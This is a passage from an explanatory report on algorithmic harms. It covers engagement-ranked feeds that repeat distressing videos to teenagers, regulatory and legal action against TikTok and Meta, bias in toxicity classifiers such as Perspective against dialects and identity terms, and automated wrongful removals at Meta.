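The same model suggests why small fixes may wear off. If pressing "not interested" halves the ratio of sad videos to others, it sets the process back by only one day. A rule against showing two sad videos in a row would still let them fill half the feed. TikTok's real system is far more complicated and keeps trying out other topics, which slows the process or stops it early. But the loop needs only a feed that repeatedly acts on a signal in which distress registers as interest. Unlike the political "rabbit holes" that researchers looked for on YouTube, it does not require the videos to become more extreme.

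Amnesty International tested for such a loop in *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025). Its researchers opened three TikTok accounts in France, gave their ages as 13, and lingered on any videos about sadness that appeared. Within 15 to 20 minutes, videos about mental health almost filled all three feeds, and up to half of those were sad or depressive. Videos expressing suicidal thoughts appeared in two of the feeds within 45 minutes. According to Computer Weekly, Amnesty found that TikTok still exposed vulnerable users to content that normalises self-harm and despair, despite the safeguards it had announced since 2024.

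Test accounts follow a script, so they can show how the feed responds to certain behaviour but not how many people behave that way. A real 13-year-old might scroll past the first sad video, or watch it and then send football clips to a friend. New accounts also have almost no history, so a few minutes of lingering affect the feed more than they would on an account with years of use. Test accounts also cannot show whether the feed makes people sadder, which is the harm that matters.

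In 2025 the Washington Post analysed viewing histories donated by nearly 900 American TikTok users and found that mental health videos were "stickier" than many other topics, including politics and cats. Watching one led more readily to others on the same topic, and they were harder to get rid of afterwards. The donors were volunteers, and their records can't show what they would have seen under another ranking. But the histories are better evidence that the loop occurs in ordinary use than results from three new accounts.

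The most informative study of Instagram is one by Meta that Reuters reported in October 2025. Meta's researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then examined what the app had shown them over three months. Material that the researchers called "eating disorder adjacent", such as close attention to body parts and judgements about body types, made up 10.5% of what the 223 most affected teenagers saw and 3.3% of what the others saw. The researchers wrote that they could not establish whether the feelings or the content came first.

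### Whether feeds cause distress or find it

The loop would produce this ambiguity. If unhappy teenagers linger on unhappy videos, their feeds will contain more of them even if the videos do no harm. *The Longitudinal Association Between Social-Media Use and Depressive Symptoms* (Heffer, Good and colleagues, 2019) followed young Canadians for several years and found that heavier use did not predict later depression. Among adolescent girls, though, depressive symptoms predicted heavier use later. This supports the view that platforms mainly attract people who are already struggling.

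The best evidence on the other side comes from comparisons in which people's moods did not determine who used the platform. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004, and *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students at colleges that had it with students at colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 SD. It had no engagement-ranked feed for most of that time, so the cause was probably something else, and the researchers suggest that students compared themselves unfavourably with their peers. The study is therefore evidence of harm from social media, but provides hardly any evidence of harm from recommender systems.

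In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid randomly selected users to leave one platform for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, while a control group left for only one week. Reported mood improved by 0.060 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.041 among those who left Instagram. The Instagram gain seemed to come from women under 25.

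An average effect this small is compatible with severe harm to a few people, although sceptics reasonably say it cannot explain a crisis in young people's mental health. If leaving Instagram did nothing for 98 people in every 100 and improved the other two by 2 SD each, the average improvement would be 0.04 SD. The harmful-sequence argument is about people like those two. None of these studies tests it directly, because quitting a platform removes friends, news and football clips along with any run of distressing videos.

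A better test would leave people on the platform and randomly withhold only the safeguard against repetition. TikTok ran such a test in early 2022, when it withheld a safeguard of this kind from about 10% of its American users, an estimated 15 million people, according to Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges*. *Razkrili dokumente*, from the Slovenian news site 24ur, reports that an internal TikTok document obtained by Bloomberg described the aim as balancing safety with measuring the effect on daily active users and other key figures. The published accounts don't mention TikTok measuring how the two groups felt, although it had a randomised design and a sample larger than any academic could recruit.

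The document came from a review of the account of a 16-year-old boy in the group without the safeguard. He died by suicide in February 2022. According to *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026), he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks. Of these, 73% had themes of sadness or personal struggle, and 10% broke TikTok's own rules against normalising suicide or self-harm. Even a moderation system that caught every violation would therefore have left most of the videos in his feed.

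*Razkrili dokumente* notes that one viewing history cannot prove that the videos caused a death. It also cites a systematic review that found evidence both that some material about suicide raises the risk for vulnerable people and that stories of people who got through a crisis and found help can be protective. A fix that reduced all videos about suicide would also reduce the protective ones, but telling the two kinds apart is harder than counting how many videos share a theme.

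### The European Commission's preliminary findings

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the serious risks their services create and to take effective measures against them. The European Commission, which enforces the act, therefore doesn't have to prove that a feed made a particular person ill. In 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings on both of the failures described here. These are formal accusations, and the companies may inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

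The first case, in February, concerned compulsive use. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to the Commission, TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also found that users could easily dismiss TikTok's time-management tools, and that parental controls took time and skill to set up. It wants TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, add effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender.

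The Commission made much the same case against Meta in July 2026 (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*). It told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". In both cases it relied on the companies' risk reports, internal data and answers to its questions, along with published research and interviews with experts, including some in behavioural addiction. The results from Allcott, Gentzkow and Song support the complaint about weak tools, since people with a better time limit used their phones less.

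*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Carolina Are, a researcher quoted in the article, thinks courts and policymakers are still testing whether "addictive" is the correct term. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), published by the legal scholars' forum Verfassungsblog, criticizes the Meta case more sharply, calling its legal basis contestable and its purpose partly symbolic.

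On 6 November 2026 the Commission turned to harmful sequences in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials said they knew of no regulator that had taken such action against an engagement-based recommender before. Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose legal videos that followed TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day", because they wanted to show harm from repetition alone.

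The Commission concluded that TikTok's safeguards do not work. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, "not interested" stops having an effect after a while, and the feed remains too repetitive despite TikTok's attempts to vary it. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports the Commission's explanation that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' express choices to see less of something. If so, TikTok already receives a direct statement of what users want but relies more on viewing time, which is a worse proxy.

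TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements and that users have direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the Commission is keeping its test methods secret. This is a sensible way to stop platforms from gaming the tests, but nobody else can check how much repetition the Commission found or how quickly the effect of pressing "not interested" wore off.

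In its 2025 risk report, TikTok accepts that repeated viewing can harm people even when each video follows the rules, and describes "dispersion models" that avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok never states in the report how much repetition it tolerates. To support its rating of the remaining risk as "medium", TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Removals are a poor proxy for safety here, because dispersion applies to videos that break no rule. TikTok could remove every violation and still show someone a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

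The Commission's main demand is that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences and disable viewing time as a recommendation signal. This would break the loop at its source, but it would have drawbacks that the findings do not quantify. People press buttons on very few videos, so TikTok would know much less about most users, including those happy with their feeds. Likes would probably matter more, and a lonely teenager may well like a video about loneliness. TikTok could try the change on a random group of users and ask them about their feeds. The Commission also wants it to test the algorithm regularly.

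An official also said that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the non-personalised feed that the law requires it to offer, according to Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure”*, which relays a report by Politico. TikTok could cite this as proof that people want personalisation, but it might equally show that they don't know about the option or find it dull. Someone who wants fewer videos about dieting may still want a feed based on her other interests.

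By 9 November 2026 the Commission had issued no final decision in any of these cases. Confirmed breaches could bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and in earlier cases the process took a year or more. TikTok had not yet paid the Commission a fine, Mediafax notes, and could avoid one by offering changes the Commission accepts, as it did in a case about advertising. A separate inquiry into "rabbit holes" on Instagram and Facebook remains open. The Commission has also proposed a KIDS Act that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

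### The American trials

American juries have had to decide whether a platform harmed a particular person, a question the Commission could avoid. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a 20-year-old woman who had used Google's YouTube since she was six and had started using Instagram later in childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive, and made Meta responsible for 70%, according to KIOS's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

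FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the defence disputed that "social media addiction" is scientifically valid and attributed the plaintiff's troubles to her home life. Google also argued that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that Meta and Google have both appealed.

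The verdict may influence thousands of similar cases, but it does not settle the scientific dispute. The case concerned one woman, who blamed features including notifications and autoplay as well as recommendations, so the verdict can't show how much the ranking contributed. The day before, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but that case has less bearing on feeds because it was about child predators on Instagram and Facebook and about Meta's misleading statements on safety.

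The documents released through the trials and related lawsuits have been more useful. One Meta document at the Los Angeles trial read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that another document showed 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, though Instagram's minimum age is 13. These documents suggest a conflict of interest, because if Meta wanted children to keep coming back, its systems were working as intended.

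School districts suing Meta cited another internal study, from 2020, in filings that Reuters reported in November 2025. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project and says its method was flawed. The objection has some merit, because participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. But the academic experiments have the same problem, and they found effects in the same direction.

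New York's lawsuit against TikTok, parts of which became public in October 2026, describes a way around that problem. The state alleges that in 2023 TikTok ran three experiments, with more than 63,000 placements in total, in which some users got a refresh button that did nothing. A dummy button can help separate the effect of new recommendations from the effect of believing the feed has been reset. But TikTok allegedly used it to measure time on the app and advertising revenue. It allegedly did not tell the users, some of whom were children trying to escape distressing videos. One product manager objected that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give people control.

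If New York's account is right, TikTok's withheld safeguard and dummy buttons look more like a conflict of interest than a mistake in the objective. A company that checks a safeguard's effect on revenue before deciding how widely to offer it already knows that its proxy can diverge from its users' interests. The state also alleges that the working button reset recommendations for only 200 videos, after which TikTok went back to using the person's earlier history. The boy whose account TikTok reviewed had been watching more than 500 videos a day, so at that rate a reset would have lasted him less than a day.

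## Toxicity classifiers that miss context and dialect

Feeds infer what people want from what they watch and click. Toxicity classifiers learn from a more direct source, the judgments of people who read the comments. This avoids the main weakness of engagement as a proxy, but each comment's label still depends on how much of the conversation those people saw, who they were, and how their judgments were combined.

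Researchers have studied these problems most closely in Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Two of the experiments on Facebook, X and Reddit used Jigsaw's classifiers. A website sends Perspective a comment and receives a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* suggests using the score to give feedback to commenters, help moderators review comments, or let readers filter out the worst. The service has processed as many as 500 million requests a day, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*.

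### Judging words without the conversation

Jigsaw calls a rude or unreasonable comment toxic if it is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". To train a model to detect such comments, it asked people to rate comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy", according to an archived version of its page. *When computers learn to swear*, Google's launch announcement, describes how the model then scored each new comment by its similarity to comments people had called toxic.

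The definition refers to somebody leaving a discussion, but the raters did not watch any discussions. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) points out that they saw the text of a comment without any information about its author or setting. The raters therefore had to guess how the comment would affect readers, knowing neither them nor the person who wrote it.

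Suppose the comment "you absolute idiot" appears 100 times on a forum. In 80 cases a friend is teasing a friend, and in 20 somebody is attacking a newcomer. Raters who see only the three words will mostly call them toxic, so all 100 comments get that label. A classifier that flags all 100 has perfect precision and recall when measured against those labels, though only 20 of the comments would drive anyone away. A better classifier that somehow recognised the teasing would be marked wrong on those 80 comments, and further training would teach it to flag them. This is a specification failure like the one in click ranking, where predicting the proxy more accurately doesn't help. A medical system can have the same fault if its labels record what patients cost instead of how ill they are.

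Perspective's later development mostly improved the predictions. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on 38 million labelled records, with English heavily over-represented. The model reads text byte by byte instead of matching it against a fixed vocabulary, so it is less likely to miss a misspelled insult or a hostile emoji. But the labels still came from people rating comments for toxicity, and training on more of them brings the model closer to those people's judgements, whether or not the judgements are right.

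### Identity words

The first well-known fault in Perspective had a different cause. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Users discovered the problem, although Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* says that Jigsaw had already tested the model on held-back data and checked that the raters' labels were accurate.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced a toxicity classifier's bias to the mix of comments in its training data, which came from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's article discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training data had the same share, every 100,000 comments included 500 with the word "gay", and 288 of those were toxic. A model that flagged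 every comment containing the word would have been right about 58% of those comments.

To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues generated 77,000 short sentences by inserting identity terms into templates, half of them toxic ("I hate all…") and half harmless. They then retrained the model with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles that used the over-represented terms harmlessly. An index of how unevenly false positives were spread across the terms fell 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not reduce it. The model's overall score on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959 out of 1, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem or the improvement.

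Scoring "I am a gay man" as toxic is closer to a failure on unfamiliar inputs than to a specification failure. Few raters would call that sentence toxic, so the target was right for it, but the model had seen too few examples like it. More data helped for that reason, but it would not have helped if the raters themselves had objected to the sentence.

### Dialect, and who does the rating

Sap and colleagues found a case in which the raters did object. African American English (AAE) is a dialect used by many African Americans and some other people. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In AAE, the second sentence is an ordinary way of saying the first.

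The researchers examined two widely used collections of crowd-labelled tweets, one of 24,783 and one of 99,996. In both, tweets in AAE were more likely to have a label such as "offensive" or "abusive". Classifiers trained on these labels exaggerated the pattern. Among tweets that raters had not called offensive, the first classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. Among tweets that raters had not called abusive, the second wrongly marked 26.0% of those in AAE as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in English typical of white users.

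The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). Its accuracy on AAE tweets is consistent with its false positive rate only if raters had labelled at least seven in eight of those tweets offensive, in which case a classifier that labels almost every tweet offensive is almost always right. The share was this high partly because the collection began with a search for words from a hate speech database, some of which are everyday words in AAE. A company that compared accuracy between the two groups would have concluded that its classifier favoured AAE speakers.

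The bias carried over to tweets from other sources. In a collection of 56 million, the classifiers were more than twice as likely to mark AAE tweets as offensive or abusive. In another collection, where users had reported their race, tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be marked offensive. These comparisons assume that tweets in different dialects are, on average, equally toxic. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found a bias against AAE in all five.

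These findings could reflect either bad labels or an odd selection of tweets. To separate the two, Sap and colleagues had new raters judge 1,351 tweets, with five ratings each under three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its probable dialect, and the third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. The groups rated the same words, so any difference had to come from what the raters knew. In the first group, raters judged that the tweet could offend somebody in 42.5% of ratings of AAE tweets. This fell to 33.1% when raters knew the dialect and 30.1% when they considered race. The share of ratings in which raters were offended themselves fell from 26.9% to 18.0% in the race condition.

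This is the best evidence that the target was at fault, but it doesn't show that the lower figures are correct. Three-quarters of the raters were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, as the paper acknowledges. A stronger test would compare all three groups with AAE speakers who had read the whole exchange. Even then, labels that are right for most AAE tweets would be wrong for some, because a word that members of a group have reclaimed can still be an insult from an outsider.

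Raters' opinions affect their labels, as does their knowledge. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) studied who labels what as toxic. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation and language, the study found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call AAE toxic. The 2021 study also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on that scale. Hiring raters without asking how their attitudes affected their answers was enough to cause this, even if nobody at Jigsaw held such views.

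Technical corrections have had limited success. VentureBeat reports that researchers at the Allen Institute tried state-of-the-art methods for removing bias from toxicity classifiers, but that the classifiers still disproportionately flagged text from Black people. Incorrect labels could explain this, since a method that leaves the labels unchanged does not identify which ones are wrong.

### Testing one distinction at a time

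A single accuracy figure can hide all these problems. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) used functional testing, a method from software engineering that checks one specific ability at a time. They interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 3,728 short test cases covering 29 abilities. Many of the tests pair a hateful sentence with a harmless one that shares its words or structure.

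In December 2020 they tried the cases on Perspective, using its score for attacks on identity and counting anything above 50% as hateful. It got 89.5% of the hateful cases right but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. The pairs show where it went wrong:

| What the pair tests | Hateful version | Correct | Harmless version | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | Swearing at a group | 100% | Swearing about one's day | 98.0% |
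| Slurs | A slur used as an insult | 66.0% | A slur reclaimed by its targets | 28.4% |
| Negation | Saying a group's lives do not matter | 96.4% | "No Muslim deserves to die" and similar | 3.8% |
| Quotation | Calling a group scum | 98.6% | Quoting such a remark to condemn it | 15.6% |

A good score on one half of a pair means little unless the classifier also does well on the other half. SiftNinja, a commercial rival, got every case of harmless swearing right but caught only 1.4% of the hateful swearing, because it labeled nearly everything harmless.

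Perspective's poor result on slurs has two possible explanations. Its raters may have mistaken reclaimed slurs for attacks, in which case the model learned its target faithfully and the target was wrong. Or the raters may have recognized the difference and the model failed to learn it. The swearing pair also requires distinguishing hostile from friendly uses of one word, which is much the same skill, and Perspective did this almost perfectly. It was also right about 73.3% of the cases with a reclaimed insult for women, but wrong about all 19 with the n-word. The model could therefore take account of how a word was used when it had been trained to do so.

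Röttger and colleagues also trained two copies of the language model BERT, one on each of the tweet collections that Sap and colleagues had studied. One copy got 89.5% of the reclaimed uses of the n-word right and the other got none. Since the copies had the same design, the difference almost certainly came from the tweets and their labels. But the test can't show whether raters had mislabelled reclaimed slurs or had hardly seen any, and Röttger and colleagues say that it offers only indirect insight into causes. Jigsaw could find out by giving the 81 test sentences to its usual raters. It would need new labels if they called the sentences attacks, and more examples or a better model if they called them harmless.

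The negation pair hardly needs that check. Probably few raters would object to "No Muslim deserves to die", so a score of 3.8% suggests that the model is weak. The distinction matters in practice because a company can reasonably wait for a stronger model if its current one is weak, but not if the target is wrong.

These percentages come from sentences that the researchers made up, averaging nine words each, so they are not error rates for a real website. HateCheck also covers only cases with clear answers. The researchers discarded cases on which their annotators disagreed, and left out humour altogether because people differ too much over when it is hateful.

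This kind of test is also hard to carry over to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten more languages but dropped those for reclaimed slurs, the most relevant to how a community uses its own words, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. Other faults need a different kind of test. Nogara and colleagues (2023) compared Perspective's scores for Twitter conversations and Wikipedia summaries in several languages, and found that German text consistently scored as more toxic, regardless of topic. Lees and colleagues had described their new model as reasonably unbiased across languages, but they had tested whether particular identity terms raised the score. A model can pass that test and still score a whole language too high. A site that applied the same threshold to every language would then remove more of its German users' posts.

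### What a majority label leaves out

When raters disagree about a comment, engineers usually give it the label that most of them chose. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), by Jigsaw researchers, describes toxicity classification as "inherently complex and subjective". Keeping only the majority label removes the raters' disagreement from the data but doesn't resolve it.

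In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured how much this hides, using 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw had published with four to ten ratings each. They first had to separate real disagreement from carelessness, so they measured how often people contradict themselves, using 100,696 ratings from people who had judged the same comment more than once.

Suppose six raters out of ten call a comment toxic. On comments about as contested as this, people gave a different answer the second time in 29.1% of cases. If each rating departs from the rater's settled view with probability p, two ratings by the same person differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which makes p about 17.6%. The share of raters whose settled view is "toxic", s, then has to satisfy

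s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p = 0.6

and comes to about 65%. So even after allowing for slips, around a third of people consistently think the comment is acceptable, while the dataset records it simply as toxic.

Gordon and colleagues applied this correction to a popular model for the Jigsaw data and to a hypothetical perfect model that always predicts the majority label. AUC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

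| Model and standard | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real model, against majority labels | 0.527 | 0.827 | 0.973 |
| Real model, against individuals' settled views | 0.514 | 0.499 | 0.726 |
| Perfect model, against individuals' settled views | 0.774 | 0.494 | 0.734 |

The real model appears to need little improvement when it is scored against majority labels, but it is mediocre when scored against individual people's judgements. Even if it predicted every majority label correctly, its AUC on those judgements would rise by only 0.008. Its precision would rise from about half to three-quarters, because it would stop flagging comments that hardly anyone minds. Its recall would stay at about half, because the other half of all "toxic" judgements come from people whom the majority outvoted, and a model that correctly predicts the majority label misses those judgements.

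The size of the gap is uncertain. A second way of estimating slips gives the perfect model a recall of 0.623, and some of the disagreement might disappear if raters saw the whole conversation. However, the same correction leaves a perfect model with 99.7% accuracy at identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, so crowd workers do not always disagree this much.

Labeling comments by majority vote does not match Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which asks whether a comment is likely to make *someone* leave. If three raters in ten find a comment intolerable, the majority label is "not toxic", though the comment might drive away nearly a third of its readers. Those readers may not be a random sample. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and those who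 had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. A platform could reasonably argue that it has to make one decision about each comment and that following the majority is fair, but majority labels can override the judgments of the people most likely to need protection.

A lower threshold helps somewhat. The filter that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested hid a post if the classifier predicted that a third of raters would object, but that figure doesn't show which raters they would be. Gordon and colleagues later developed "jury learning", in which a model predicts how individual raters would judge a comment and the operator chooses whose judgements to count. In a test, moderators chose juries that were more diverse than the full pool of raters, which changed 14% of decisions, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The method requires somebody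 to choose the jury openly, but it doesn't establish which jury is right, and a moderator could just as easily pick one that shares his opinions.

### Models that read a written policy

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will run until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. It cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone product of this kind. Researchers will lose a shared measure of toxicity, though it was imperfect because Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without notice, after which the same text could get a different score.

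Many sites will probably replace their toxicity classifiers with a general-purpose language model, as Meta has begun to do with parts of its own moderation. The operator gives the model a post and a policy written in ordinary language, and the model classifies whether the post breaks the policy. The forum software company Discourse recommends a feature of this kind in a support thread, *Discourse Google Perspective API*, because each community can adapt it. One user complained that his model, Gemini Flash 2.0, was no longer good enough for his community, and the company told him to try a newer version. Whether that was good advice depends on the kind of error he was seeing.

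A newer model should do better on the sentences with negation and quotation that Perspective got wrong in 2020, since they contained the necessary information and people understood them easily. A model that can follow a long argument ought to understand "No Muslim deserves to die". Functional tests can check this, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) used them to do so, though a model from 2023 is a poor guide to current ones. The 2023 audit of Twitter's feed found that GPT-4's labels led to broadly the same conclusions as readers' own, but this is evidence of average agreement across thousands of posts, and a moderator has to judge each post correctly.

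A more capable model only partly solves the problem of missing context. A language model can read a whole thread and might infer that two people calling each other idiots are friends, but only if the platform supplies the thread. Even then, the thread may not show that they have been friends for years, or that a harmless-looking photograph of a house shows the home of the person under attack. A more capable model makes better use of the context it has, which makes it more worthwhile to send more, but someone still has to decide to pay for that and accept the loss of privacy.

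It is harder to predict how well language models will handle dialect. Their training text contains far more AAE than any one crowd worker is likely to have read, and an operator can instruct a model to take dialect into account, much as Sap and colleagues instructed their raters. But developers and researchers have used Perspective's scores to label data, filter training text and grade language models, so the old ratings may have influenced the new systems. This concern is stronger for languages with little text online, because a model has fewer examples of ordinary usage to offset a bad label. A good test would repeat the experiment with the 1,351 tweets, giving a model the text alone, then the text with its dialect identified, then the full conversation, and comparing its answers with those of people who speak the dialect.

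The choice of comparison matters because a better model would score worse against the old labels. Suppose raters who lacked context wrongly called 300 of 1,000 AAE tweets offensive. A model that judged all 1,000 correctly would score 70% against those labels, while one that copied the raters' mistakes would score 100%. A company that used this benchmark to choose between them would pick the worse model.

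A more capable model does not fix a vague policy. Suppose a rule bans attacks on people because of their religion but allows criticism of religious beliefs, and a post says, "You would have to be a fool to believe that." A believer could take this as a personal insult, while the person who wrote it would say that she was criticising an idea. Two excellent models could classify this post differently, and so could one model given two wordings of the same rule, without either answer being a misreading. The platform might end the disagreement by specifying that insults aimed at believers in general count as attacks, but it would then be changing its policy. A strong model can identify such gaps before anyone enforces the rule, but the people responsible for the platform should decide how to fill them.

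Consistent moderation has a drawback when users disagree about what should be removed. Imagine 1,000 borderline posts, each of which 60% of users would remove and 40% would keep. Human reviewers drawn at random from those users would remove about 600 of the posts, and each decision would agree with a randomly chosen user 52% of the time. A model that follows the majority would remove all 1,000 and agree with users 60% of the time, which makes it the better moderator by that measure. But if the 40% are mostly speakers of one dialect, who see nothing wrong with the posts because that is how they talk, replacing the reviewers with the model would take down about 400 more of their posts.

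## Wrongful removals and account bans at Meta

A classifier's errors matter most when a platform acts on them automatically. Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Much of what outsiders know about individual mistakes comes from journalists and from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions and overturn those it finds wrong. In two of the Board's cases, software worked as designed but removed posts that Meta's rules allowed.

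### Breast cancer posts removed as nudity

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted an image on Instagram for a breast cancer campaign called Pink October. Its eight photographs showed symptoms of the disease, and five included uncovered nipples. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a classifier trained to identify nudity in photographs removed the post without human involvement. The company, then called Facebook, banned images of uncovered female nipples but explicitly allowed them for breast cancer awareness.

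The classifier correctly detected nudity in the photographs. But the written rule had an exception to its ban on nudity, and the software enforced only the ban. A better nudity detector would still have removed the post, so this was a specification failure. A prediction error probably contributed, because the automated process also failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared on the image in Portuguese.

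The user appealed, but Facebook noticed the mistake only when the Board took up the case. Facebook restored the post in December, after the October campaign had ended, and then argued that the Board should drop the case because nobody disagreed any more. The Board refused. If it had agreed, the company could have avoided scrutiny by correcting whichever posts the Board selected.

In July 2021, Instagram began using improved software to detect text about breast cancer. Over 30 days in early 2023, the software sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025). This was an improvement, though the figure doesn't show how many of those posts the reviewers kept or how many similar posts the system still removed. The fix was also incomplete. Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle*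 (2025) concerns fifteen more posts that the company wrongly removed, including pictures of mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos. Better text detection may not help when a post's meaning is in its picture.

### One wrong entry in a matching bank

Meta also finds posts to remove by comparing them with material its reviewers have already judged. It stores this material in "banks" and converts each image into a string of data called a hash, which software uses to find matching posts. Depending on the bank's settings, Meta may delete a matching post, cover it with a warning screen or take no action.

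The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how a reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon to an image bank for criminal organisations, even though Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image enters this kind of bank. The cartoon imitated the crest of Colombia's national police and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. In January 2022 the software removed a copy that a user had posted 16 months earlier, along with other copies across the platform. The user's post had three views and no reports.

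Every post the system removed was a copy of the banked cartoon, so its matching precision was 100%. But the cartoon didn't break Meta's rules, so the system's precision in enforcing those rules was zero for this image, and more thorough matching would only have removed more copies.

Users appealed 215 of the removals, and reviewers sided with them 210 times. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, where it could trigger more removals. The pattern set off an alert to Meta's engineers around the time the post came down, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case.

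To fix this, Meta only needed someone to act on the alert it already had. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta reassess a banked image when appeals against its removal often succeed. It also asked Meta to publish its banks' error rates for each policy, because the company did not measure their accuracy by policy. Meta let the Board see how many copies the software had removed but barred it from publishing the number, saying the figure did not accurately reflect the banks' quality.

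### When the penalty is the whole account

Most violations of Meta's rules can lead to a strike, which expires after a year, and Meta closes accounts that collect too many strikes. For the gravest violations, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, it closes the account after a single violation. If Meta wrongly finds one of these violations, the user can lose a business and years of photographs rather than a single post.

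Since 2025 journalists have documented bans that Meta later reversed. Slashdot, relaying BBC reports, describes a woman who lost her dress shop's Instagram account, which had more than 5,000 followers. Instagram restored it after the BBC sent questions to Meta's press office, then suspended her personal account five minutes later. Another user spent a month appealing his ban. The BBC understood that a human moderator had checked his case in June and upheld the ban, but at the end of July Instagram apologised and told him he had done nothing wrong.

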